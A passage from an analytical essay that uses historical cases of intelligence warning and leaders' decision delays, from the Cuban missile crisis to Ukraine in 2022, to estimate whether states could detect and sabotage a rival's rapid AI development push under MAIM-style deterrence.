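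Holland calculates that if the discovery had come a week to ten days later, analysts would have had to tell Kennedy that some of the missiles were ready to fire. Even in mid-October, Kennedy did not know that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba on October 4, because American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

### Israel, October 1973

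By September 25, 1973, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to go to war, according to an Israeli intelligence telegram that Ynet describes. Israel received several warnings over the next ten days. King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Prime Minister Golda Meir, though Brookings' *Enigma* says that what he told her is still disputed.

The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had decided long before October 1973 that Egypt was unlikely to attack. In a discussion recorded in Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, he called an Egyptian attack "an illogical act" and rated its probability very low. In May 1973 the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an attack and called up some of the reserves, but Egypt did not attack. An opinion article in the Daily Times, *Could Israel have thwarted the 1973 Arab attack on Yom Kippur*, argues that the analysts' correct judgement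 in May was a major reason for their mistake in October.

On the night of October 4, Ashraf Marwan, a senior Egyptian official who spied for Israel, warned that war was coming. The message never reached Meir. Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War* relays testimony that this may have been partly because the chief of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was sleepy. The next day Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, even though Zeira still thought war extremely unlikely (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). But most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, who were still at home.

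Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* follows the final day almost hour by hour. At 3:50 a.m. on October 6 a phone call woke Meir with a new message from Marwan, who put the chance of an attack that evening at 99%. At 8:05 she met her advisers. Elazar wanted a large mobilization and an air strike on Syria before the attack began, while Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, wanted a smaller mobilization and no strike. Meir sided with Elazar on the mobilization and with Dayan on the strike. At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not attack first, although striking first "would make the situation much easier for us." At noon Dayan told the cabinet to expect war at six in the evening, but the sirens sounded at two.

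Meir decided within a few hours, although her advisers disagreed on both questions. But Israeli planners had counted on having about two days to call up the reserves, and she had only ten hours and ten minutes between the phone call and the attack. She would have had four more hours if the enemy had attacked when expected.

Better intelligence on the morning of 6 October 1973 would hardly have changed Israeli prime minister Golda Meir's decision against a pre-emptive air strike. She thought Israel would need American weapons and diplomatic support in the days ahead, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised Israel never to appear to have started a war.

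### China's first bomb

In January 1955 Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort to make China a nuclear power. The United States first photographed the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou in September 1959, and in December 1960 the CIA estimated that China would most probably test a bomb in 1963. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct what American officials did with this warning over nearly four years.

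One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s." In June 1961 he raised the matter with Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev answered that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained."

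On July 31, 1963, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to plan an air attack with conventional bombs. The plan took them four and a half months and needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men that far into China without losing the planes.

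Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first to work out how much a Chinese bomb would matter, in the autumn of 1963, almost three years after the CIA's estimate. He concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China couldn't reach the United States. In April 1964 he examined the options for attacking the Chinese program. He thought an attack might delay it by four or five years, but the Americans might not know all the targets, and China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

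On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. The president agreed the same day. He allowed one more approach to Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador treated the Chinese bomb as a given. China carried out the test on October 16, which was 31 days after the decision.

By then it was probably too late for the simplest kind of attack. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January, and workers at another site had made the first nuclear components in April. Bombing Lanzhou in September could have limited the number of later bombs but would not alone have prevented the first test. An attack on a data center has the same weakness once the owner has copied the weights elsewhere.

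American analysts didn't know how far China had got, because they assumed that the bomb would use plutonium. In August they estimated that the test site could be ready within two months but that the test would come after the end of the year. The day before the explosion, CIA scientists accepted that a test could happen at any time but still expected it within "six to eight months".

### Two reactors in the Middle East

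Israel faced a more definite deadline over Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Bombing a running reactor can scatter radioactive material, so Israel wanted to strike before Iraq started Osirak up. Because France's sale was public, Israel could follow the project from the beginning.

Time's *Attack* describes the debate in Prime Minister Menachem Begin's defense committee over whether to bomb Iraq's nuclear reactor. An intelligence report suggested that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year. The deputy prime minister and two other ministers still opposed a raid because they thought it would damage relations with the United States. Begin's side won, and the plan was approved in October 1980. The raid did not take place until June 7, 1981, seven to eight months later. In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility*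 (1981), the Israeli government said it had watched the reactor's construction with growing concern "for a long time."

The United States had changed presidents in the meantime. Two days after the raid, the American Embassy in Tel Aviv (1981) reminded Washington that talks with Israel about the reactor had lapsed after December, and that the new secretary of state might never have seen reports of them. The embassy thought the lapse might have contributed to Israel's decision. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* also attributes the administration's surprise to poor communication between the White House and the intelligence agencies.

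Syria, by contrast, built its reactor at Al Kibar in secret. The CIA later dated the start of construction to 2001. Israel obtained proof only in early 2007, from a Syrian official's computer, according to The New Yorker (2012). Prime Minister Ehud Olmert promised to destroy the reactor as soon as possible.

Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, took the evidence to the White House in April 2007, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. Elliott Abrams, who worked for President Bush's National Security Council, dates the visit to May in an article summarized by Daily Alert. American intelligence agreed that the building was a reactor and only months from operating. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb it. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to report it to the IAEA, demand inspections and go to the Security Council if Syria refused. Bush chose diplomacy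 and told Olmert in July.

Olmert thought diplomacy would take too long. Syria was going to load the fuel within a few months, and Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light* explains that bombing the reactor after that could have contaminated the Euphrates. Israel destroyed the reactor on September 6, 55 days after the date Abrams gives for Bush's decision.

The United States and Israel had the same photographs but disagreed about what they needed to prove before striking. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said the agency could not find the rest of a weapons program, such as a plant to separate plutonium or any work on a warhead. The Algemeiner's *New Details of 2007 Syria Operation May Provide Insight into Iran Attack* presents this as Bush's reason for declining to strike. Israel considered a hostile neighbor's secret reactor sufficient reason to act.

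Participants still argue about how much the missing evidence mattered. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes how the journalist Bob Woodward defended the officials who had opposed a strike. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, called his account "revisionist and misleading." All three had taken part in the deliberations, so they had their own record to defend. Whichever side is right, the president had reason to be careful, because he had already fought one war over weapons that turned out not to exist.

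The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* points out that other governments hardly protested against the Israeli raid. The diplomatic damage that worried Washington was therefore smaller than it might have been, though an American attack could have provoked a stronger reaction.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in March and April 2021, then announced that it was withdrawing them, and massed troops there again in the autumn. The Washington Post's 2022 reconstruction, *Road to war*, describes a meeting in October 2021 at which American intelligence and military leaders told President Biden that Vladimir Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion. The United States had about four months' warning of the invasion.

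The main American decisions followed within two months. Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow in early November to warn Putin that the United States knew his plans. On December 7 Biden threatened Putin with severe economic sanctions in a video call, and the next day he told reporters he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The United States also sent weapons and released an unusual amount of its intelligence to the public.

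Many allies were unconvinced. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had expected an attack, while French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began on February 24 and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the country's economy.

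French analysts were right that the war would be extremely expensive for Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too, or that it would stop him. Zeira had reasoned the same way about Sadat, and the CIA's estimators about Khrushchev. Analysts of a possible AI dash could easily make the same mistake by arguing that no sensible government would risk sabotage or losing control of its own AI to gain a lead.

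Once Russia moved, the doubt disappeared. The European Union adopted its first sanctions on February 23 and much harsher ones over the following days. It could act quickly because officials had spent the winter preparing the sanctions, even in capitals where people doubted they would be needed.

### The intervals compared

The intervals in the first column start from the order for a weapons program or its first construction, from Sadat's decision in 1973, and from the arrival of equipment or troops in Cuba and Ukraine. "Good evidence" means evidence that could have supported a decision, which excludes rumors.

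| Case | Start to good evidence | Evidence to leader's briefing | Briefing to decision | Decision to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 4 weeks | 1 day | 5 days | 3 days, to the blockade |
| Israel, 1973 | 10 days | About a day | 4–6 hours | Call-up at once, with the attack under 6 hours away |
| China's bomb (US) | 4 years 8 months | 15 months | 3 years 9 months | No attack |
| Osirak (Israel) | Short, because the sale was public | Unclear | Unclear, but at least months | 7–8 months |
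| Al Kibar (Israel) | About 6 years | Days | Aim chosen at once, final approval after 6 months | Hours |
| Al Kibar (US) | About 6 years | Weeks | 2–3 months | No attack |
| Ukraine (US) | Weeks | Weeks | 2 months | 11 weeks, to the first sanctions |

The decision times range from a few hours to almost four years, with two to three months in the middle. Small changes in how a decision is defined would change some of these times greatly. If Olmert's decision was his promise in the spring, Israel decided about Al Kibar in days and then spent months preparing and seeking American help. If it was the final approval on the eve of the raid, the decision took half a year.

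The time leaders take to decide could be decisive in the imagined case, where country B succeeded with 19 days to spare. If its leaders had decided in five days, as Kennedy did, the margin would have been 35 days. If they had taken 90 days, which is close to the time Bush took to decide what to do about Syria, the sabotage would have come 50 days too late.

### Why leaders wait

Historians first explained such delays by studying the information leaders received. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, but also signs pointing to attacks elsewhere or to no attack at all. She called the misleading or irrelevant material "noise". The signals are easy to pick out in hindsight, which makes the officials look more foolish than they were.

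The intelligence on Cuba was noisy too. Refugees began reporting missiles on the island before any had arrived, and many of them had actually seen anti-aircraft weapons. Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator, claimed that there were missile bases but wouldn't name his sources. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* says that because such claims were partisan, many in Kennedy's cabinet became more willing to dismiss the whole idea. A true report can therefore slow a decision if the leader has reason to distrust its source.

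Noise explains less of what happened after the evidence was clear. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence rather than those who collect or analyze it. His *Surprise Attack* (1982) adds that victims of surprise have often had some warning but responded too late. The October 1973 war fits this pattern only partly, since Zeira's analysts gave Meir the wrong estimate until the last night. In the other cases, leaders had either received good evidence or, over Cuba, restricted the flights that could have provided it.

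Waiting can be reasonable, because a response costs something even if the threat turns out to be false. A simple rule compares the two:

respond if probability of the threat × harm that the response would prevent > cost of responding

If calling up reservists would do a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, a leader should do it whenever the probability of the threat is above 5%. If bombing a data center would do four-fifths of the harm it would prevent, the probability needs to be above 80%. If an action would do more harm than it would prevent, the leader shouldn't take it even when the threat is certain. Meir thought a first strike might lose Israel its American support, which is why she mobilized but did not strike after a warning that an attack was 99% likely.

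The rule also shows why an argument about consequences can last longer than one about facts. From December 1960 American officials broadly agreed that China was building a bomb, but they disagreed about how much harm it would do. Robert Johnson's studies lowered the estimate of harm until an attack no longer seemed worthwhile. With AI, estimates would vary much more. One adviser might expect a rival's success to mean permanent domination, while another expects a better chatbot and some new cyberweapons. Spying on the data center would not settle that disagreement.

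False alarms make leaders slower to respond the next time. Betts pointed out that a more sensitive warning system will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and people then take its warnings less seriously. Israel's experience in May 1973 is the standard example. Russia's withdrawal in April 2021 probably had a similar effect on some European governments, which also remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a document in which US Air Force analysts predicted that China might test a bomb in late 1961, three years too early. An intelligence service that predicted dangerous AI three years too early would have trouble getting leaders to listen when it was right.

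Leaders who want allies' support before acting have to wait for it. Suppose a government won't act without three allies, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing within a month. If the allies decide independently, the chance that all three agree in time is 34%. Allies who share intelligence and talk to each other don't decide independently, so the real figure could be higher, but they can also share the same doubts. Kennedy and Johnson tried for more than three years to win Soviet help against China and never got it. Israel acted much sooner over Al Kibar because Olmert was willing to go ahead without Washington.

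Elections and changes of government can add to the delay. Holland writes that Kennedy, with congressional elections approaching, at first treated the Soviet buildup in Cuba mainly as a domestic problem. In September 1964 Johnson was running for president as the candidate of peace, though Burr and Richelson say nobody can know how much this affected his decision. A transition between American presidents lasts about 11 weeks. If every presidential election brought in a new president, a six-month dash starting on a random day would have about an 18% chance of overlapping with a transition.

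Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent. He finds that general warnings seldom lead to action, and that prevention depends on specific intelligence and on leaders willing to listen. The photographs of October 14 gave Kennedy specific evidence about missiles. The photographs of Al Kibar were just as specific about the reactor, but Hayden still had no answer to his question about the rest of the weapons program. Intelligence about an AI project could fall short in the same way if it proved that AI systems were doing all the research but not that the result would be dangerous.

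### How far this applies to AI

Six famous cases are a poor sample for predicting how long a decision about AI would take. Historians write about crises that ended in a war, a strike or a narrow escape. A warning that a leader set aside, with no terrible result, probably left little trace. Adding such cases would lengthen the typical decision time, and in some of them the leader never decided. On the other hand, officials may have settled many smaller problems in a day without attracting historians' attention.

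The sample also covers only American and Israeli decisions. A rival to an American AI project would most likely be China, and these records aren't evidence of how fast its leaders would decide. A small group that doesn't face elections could decide faster, but it could also be slower if officials hesitate to bring it bad news or propose a dangerous response.

Averages are hard to use here because the leaders faced different deadlines. Meir decided in hours because she expected war that evening. Bush and Olmert had months before Syria would load the fuel, and they used most of them. The Johnson administration did not decide what to do about China until the last weeks before the test. If leaders tend to take most of the time available, a rival that detects a dash three months earlier won't gain three months of margin. Leaders would also decide faster in a short dash than the table's longer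 intervals suggest.

But leaders can hurry only if they know the deadline, and they often had it wrong. The Egyptians and Syrians attacked four hours before Dayan expected them, and China tested months earlier than the CIA had predicted in August, much as the Soviet Union had surprised the agency in 1949. All these errors left leaders with less time than they thought. An intelligence recursion would make such errors more likely, because its later steps could go much faster than its earlier ones. An AI project may also lack a visible last step like the loading of fuel into a reactor.

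No government has yet had to decide whether to disable another state's AI project, so leaders facing that decision would have no precedent to follow. The target might be a private company's data center that also served hospitals and banks. Leaders would also have options that Kennedy lacked, such as a cyberattack that looks like an equipment failure. This would do less political damage than an air raid, so they might approve it sooner and on weaker evidence. Robert Johnson likewise thought in 1964 that covert action against China was the most politically feasible kind, provided that the United States could deny involvement, but his superiors never approved it.

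A reasonable estimate of the decision lag is about a week if the evidence is clear, the deadline is known and somebody has already prepared the response. Otherwise, two to four months is more realistic. Both figures are judgments, and both assume that leaders eventually choose to act. Of the seven decisions in the table, only three led to an air strike or a blockade.

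## What deterrence requires of the warning

A state considering a dash can study the same crises and see that leaders with good evidence of a dangerous weapons program often argued for months and sometimes left the program alone. To deter that state, a rival has to convince its leaders that the rival will notice the project and respond, and that the response will take effect in time.

If country A's leaders give each of these an 80% chance, they will put the chance that country B stops them at 51%. They will see their odds of success as nearly even, although each part of the threat looks fairly strong.

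### When a threat is strong enough

Whether 51% deters them depends on what they could gain and lose. Suppose that success is worth 100 to country A and that failure costs it 20 in wrecked chips and wasted work. The dash is worth attempting unless

chance of failure > gain from success ÷ (gain from success + cost of failure)

which here is 83%. To get there, country A's leaders would have to put each of the three chances at about 94%.

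This is deterrence by denial, in which a state holds back because it expects to fail. Deterrence by punishment adds the threat of further harm, such as sanctions or attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If punishment raised the state's loss for failing from 20 to 100, a 50% chance of failure would be enough to deter it, and each of the three chances would need to be only 79%. David Abecassis writes in his MIRI essay that strategists often consider denial steadier and less likely to escalate. But he doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, so he expects MAIM would need to rely on punishment to work.

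The calculation also assumes that country A loses nothing by holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its program loses it, much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so even a small chance of success makes the dash worth trying. An article from the Lowy Institute goes further, arguing that states will race even if catastrophe is likely because they consider defeat worse. If country A's leaders think that holding back means losing to someone else, a loss of 50, they would prefer even certain failure, a loss of 20, and only punishment could deter them.

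Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state has to divert money from research to protection. It might choose less dangerous methods if its rivals threaten to sabotage a recursion in particular. If it ignores several warnings, its rivals will know more about its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing a dash that has already started. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would keep racing whatever the consequences if it expected such a response.

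A state may find the response it threatened too risky to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore hesitate to sabotage an American data center, and if Washington expects that, it has less reason to fear sabotage. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sorts the ways to discourage such attacks into three groups. A state can make them likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival reasons not to attack, such as transparency or shared technology. Threatening retaliation is difficult if the attacker can hide its identity.

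Deterrence depends on what the two governments believe. In the imagined 180-day dash, country B noticed after 50 days and stopped the project with 19 days to spare. If country A had thought country B would need 70 days to notice, it would have expected to finish a day before the sabotage took effect. It would have gone ahead and failed, leading to a confrontation that better information could have prevented.

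MAIM's proponents write in the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States must make its threat clear. A government can announce what it will do, but it can't easily prove how soon it would notice a dash, because explaining how it watches would help its rival hide.

### How long a response takes and lasts

Country B's response lag was 30 days, or three if it had prepared years earlier. Both the lag and the length of the delay a response causes depend on the kind of response. The entries below are rough judgments.

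| Response | Preparation | From order to effect | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Days, or longer if allies must agree | Days to months, if the rival consents | While the rival keeps its word |
| Sanctions and export controls | Weeks to months | Months to years | Until the rival finds or builds substitutes |
| Cyber operations | Months to years | Hours to days, once prepared | Days to months |
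| Force | Weeks to months | Hours to days, once prepared | Months to years |

A government can privately warn a rival the day it decides to, but the warning works only if the rival chooses to stop. Sanctions don't need the rival's consent, but they work slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would delay the next data center, but a state that already has enough chips could finish its dash with those.

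Governments can prepare a response before anyone suspects a dash, much as the European Union prepared its 2022 sanctions against Russia in advance, and that preparation doesn't count toward the response lag. A state that began preparing only after identifying a six-month dash, and then took as long as Israel did before striking Osirak, would be too late.

Even a timely response may only delay the project. Developers follow a model's performance closely during pre-training, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference and go back to the last good copy. He also says that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The effects of physical destruction last longer, but a developer can rebuild or move the work elsewhere.

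Suppose a rival interrupts the 145-day training run on day 100. The developer has a copy of the model from that morning and resumes after 30 days, so the run ends on day 175. A second 30-day interruption on day 160 would move the end to day 205. The two operations would add 60 days in total, and the rival would need a third to add more. The developer would also learn from each operation how to protect itself.

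Abecassis has seen something similar in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls this a limited sample. The results also depend on how effective the games' designers assumed sabotage would be.

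A delay can still be useful. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a six-month interruption of American work would roughly close the gap if China's own work continued. A shorter delay could give diplomats time to negotiate, or analysts time to find out whether the project was dangerous. But a government that counts on stopping a project permanently, and only delays it by 30 days, has overestimated its own threat.

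Some responses remain possible after the dash succeeds. In the August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing model weights as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft helps less if the thief lacks chips, and Delaney notes that China's chip shortage might keep it uncompetitive even with the same models.

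Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. A threat to stop the leader matters most in the second phase. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together, in which case a government could still be preparing to stop its rival when it should be preparing to catch up.

### The dispute over speed

Abecassis quotes a post in which Dan Hendrycks claimed that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage." Abecassis answers that others think a recursion could plausibly move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. His essay gives no timescale. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute "days to weeks" to him, but that is their paraphrase, which they contrast with the "months to years" of most projections.

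The models of self-improvement support Hendrycks and Khoja on duration, but this doesn't settle whether a rival could respond in time. Country B had 19 days to spare in a 180-day dash and was 41 days late in a 120-day dash. Given its lags, it can respond in time only if the dash lasts at least 161 days, and a projection of "months to years" includes both shorter and longer dashes.

Hendrycks's claim that a recursion would be discernible has less support. If country B noticed the 180-day dash on day 70, it would be a day too late to act, even if Hendrycks was right about the duration and about sabotage.

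Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, argues that the possibility of a fast takeoff could lead rival governments to attack each other even if no takeoff happens. Both know that one could happen without their detecting it. A government that hears its rival is close to a breakthrough must either wait for clearer information or attack, and it may decide that retaliation would be less harmful than permanent domination. Its rival can foresee this and may attack first to protect its own project, which Arnold calls a "preemptive spiral."

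Mueller likewise thinks leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI matter more for stability than the actual pace. If a recursion would take two years but a president has heard it could take two weeks, the president will decide as if it would take two weeks. Evidence that slow takeoffs are more likely would help only if leaders trusted it during a crisis.

Rehman and two colleagues, including Michael Mazarr, think MAIM would make this fear worse. Since nobody could easily tell when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A dash that relied on one large data center would offer fewer targets,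 but the attacker would have to know which data center to hit.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would cause conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They expect talks, inspections and an agreed ladder of responses to make the conflict less volatile. Their reply is fair about where the danger comes from, but governments can announce threats in an afternoon, whereas inspections might take years to arrange. In the meantime, each side would have to worry about the other's sabotage as well as its AI.

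Sarah Kreps, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks a long wait for AGI is more dangerous than a short one, because governments would spend longer guessing at each other's capabilities and intentions. Faster progress might therefore improve stability. But she assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. A secret dash would lack the visibility that, in her argument, makes fast progress safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that racing itself leads developers to neglect safety and security.

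Mazarr doubts that a sudden dash will happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so neither side would get a single moment when it could dominate. If he is right, a rival has less to fear but also never gets a clear occasion to carry out a threat. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that most reports suggested Chinese experts saw no moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. He accepts that this could change if either side came to believe advantages would arrive quickly.

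### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China tries to stop it, and he breaks the argument into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
| Given that, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
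| Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he takes as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI by at least six months.

The second figure reflects Delaney's view that the strategic case for a Chinese attack is strong but that leaders and institutions might not bring themselves to do it. Chinese leaders would not trust American promises about what Washington would do once it was dominant, and states take great risks to protect their sovereignty. But China would fear escalation and might prefer to follow closely behind. Missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would be far outside normal behavior, although cyberattacks are already common.

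For the third step, he thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. Beijing might also offer to limit its own AI in return. But hawks could portray a compromise as surrender, and Washington might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

Delaney's multiplication gives the chance of a narrower outcome than his summary suggests. His second step, as defined, already includes a delay of at least six months, so his first two figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The 25% is the chance that this delay occurs and the United States then also backs down. Both figures include cases with actual attacks, so neither is the chance that a threat alone keeps the peace.

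Delaney acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second figure already depends partly on the third. All three figures are one researcher's judgments. Takeoff speed mainly affects the first, because a very fast takeoff could leave China too little time to realize what was happening. If that halved the first figure from 70% to 35%, the final result would fall to about 13%.

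### Strike now or wait

Suppose that country B has an uncertain warning and can still stop the suspected project. It loses 20 units if it strikes, whether or not the dash is real, and 100 if it misses a real dash. If a strike always works and this is the last chance to make one, striking has the lower expected loss when the probability of a dash is above 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

Now suppose that country B can wait a month, after which it will know for certain whether the dash is real. A real dash has a 10% chance of finishing during that month. If the alarm is false, country B loses nothing by waiting. If the dash is real, country B has a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of losing 20 by striking later, for an expected loss of 28. Striking at once means a certain loss of 20, so it is the better choice only if the probability of a dash is above 20 ÷ 28, or about 71%.

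In general, striking at once pays when

probability of a dash > S ÷ (q × M + (1 − q) × S)

where S is the cost of a strike, M is the cost of a missed dash, and q is the risk that a real dash finishes during the wait. This risk grows as the possible time left shrinks. If a real dash is equally likely to finish at any point up to some latest date, the thresholds are:

| Latest finish | Risk that a real dash finishes within a month | Striking at once pays above |
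|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10% | 71% |
| 4 months | 25% | 50% |
| 2 months | 50% | 33% |
| 1 month | 100% | 20% |

A government with little time should therefore strike on weaker evidence, which is more often wrong. In the earlier example of suspicious sites, the first indicator appeared at 65 sites, of which 16 hid a dash and 49 were innocent, so each site had about a 25% chance of hiding one. If every case is a last chance, 25% is above the threshold, so country B strikes all 65 sites and is wrong 49 times. If it can wait a month at 10% risk, the threshold rises to 71%, so it waits. It then strikes about 14 real projects, misses one or two, and leaves the innocent sites alone.

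Striking without waiting leads to a total loss of 1,300, compared with 448 under the patient policy. Country B's leaders value every outcome the same way and start with the same evidence in both cases, so the only difference is the time available.

A month of investigation would rarely produce certainty. Suppose instead that it produces the second, independent indicator from the same example. Country B would then strike about 14 sites, two or three of them innocent. It would miss between four and five of the 16 dashes, because some finish during the month and others don't show the indicator. The total loss would be about 730, still much less than 1,300. But leaders who waited would have to accept the risk of missing a real dash.

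Arnold's fear of a fast takeoff could lead to an unnecessary war. The risk in the middle column of the table is the leaders' own estimate, and an alarming forecast can raise it even if the rival's project hasn't changed. If leaders put the probability of a dash at 50%, raising their estimate of the risk from 10% to 30% is enough to make an immediate strike look worthwhile.

### Retaliation and other complications

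The figure of 20 for country B's loss from a strike leaves out retaliation. If country A's likely response added 40, the loss would be 60. The threshold would rise to 60% at the last chance and to 94% if country B could wait a month at 10% risk. If the loss from a strike were more than 100, country B would do better to accept a dash even if it were certain to happen. Retaliation might also be harsher after a false alarm, since country A would know it had done nothing to provoke the attack.

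Strikes can also fail. If a strike works only half the time, the last-chance threshold doubles to 40%. A strike that only delays the project raises the threshold similarly, unless the delay gives country B another chance to act.

The harm from a missed dash is even harder to estimate. James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shares Delaney's doubt that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so he sees less reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise predicts smaller first-mover advantages in war than many people assume. If the harm is set at 40 instead of 100, the last-chance threshold rises from 20% to 50%. If leaders fear that an uncontrolled AI would destroy their country and set the harm at 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%, and almost any alarm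 would justify a strike.

The example also includes only two choices, although a government could begin by asking its rival for an explanation. Asking does much less harm than a strike, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of guilt. The answer might give country B the information it was going to wait a month for, though a guilty rival would learn that it had to hurry.

Suppose country B thinks there is a 30% chance that country A, fearing a strike, will attack B's data centers during the month of waiting, causing a loss of 20. This adds 6 to the expected loss from waiting. If an immediate strike would remove this danger, country B's threshold for making one falls from 71% to 50%. Country A can do the same calculation, and each side's lower threshold gives the other another reason to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American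 AI industry resilient enough to deter such conflict. A country whose data centers can survive an attack has less reason to strike first, but its rivals are also less able to stop it from making a dash.

Frequent false alarms can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, country A gains 100 if a dash succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. If country B strikes 90% of dashes and never attacks an innocent project, a dash has an expected value of minus 8 and restraint has a value of zero, so country A holds back. But country B might reach 90% by acting on evidence so weak that it also strikes half of all innocent projects. If country A loses 20 from each of those strikes too, restraint has an expected value of minus 10, and country A does better to dash.

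## A worked estimate

In the last example, country B stopped 90% of dashes only because the example assumed it would. An estimator can replace that assumption with a figure calculated from the lags. Subtracting fixed lags from a fixed duration gives a margin, and the rival is then either in time or late. But detection is partly a matter of luck, since an employee may or may not talk, so a probability describes country B's position better. The calculation needs three inputs, all in months:

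- D is the duration of the dash.
- R is the sum of the assessment, decision and response lags.
- m is the mean detection lag, the average wait for a first signal if the dash went on indefinitely.

If D is greater than R, then

chance of acting in time = 1 − e^(−(D − R) ÷ m)

where e is about 2.718. If D is no greater than R, the chance is zero.

### Where the formula comes from

Country B needs R months after the first signal, so the signal must arrive within D − R months of the start. If a dash takes five months and R is three, a signal at the end of month 2 is just soon enough.

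The formula then assumes that detection is equally likely in each month, as long as it hasn't already happened. If m is six months, the chance is about one in six a month. Observers who looked once a month would miss the project twice in a row with a probability of 5/6 × 5/6, or 69%. If they looked every day, with a chance of 1 in 180 each time, they would miss it for two months with a probability of 71.6%. With continuous watching, the probability is e^(−2/6), or 71.7%, which leaves a 28% chance that they notice in time.

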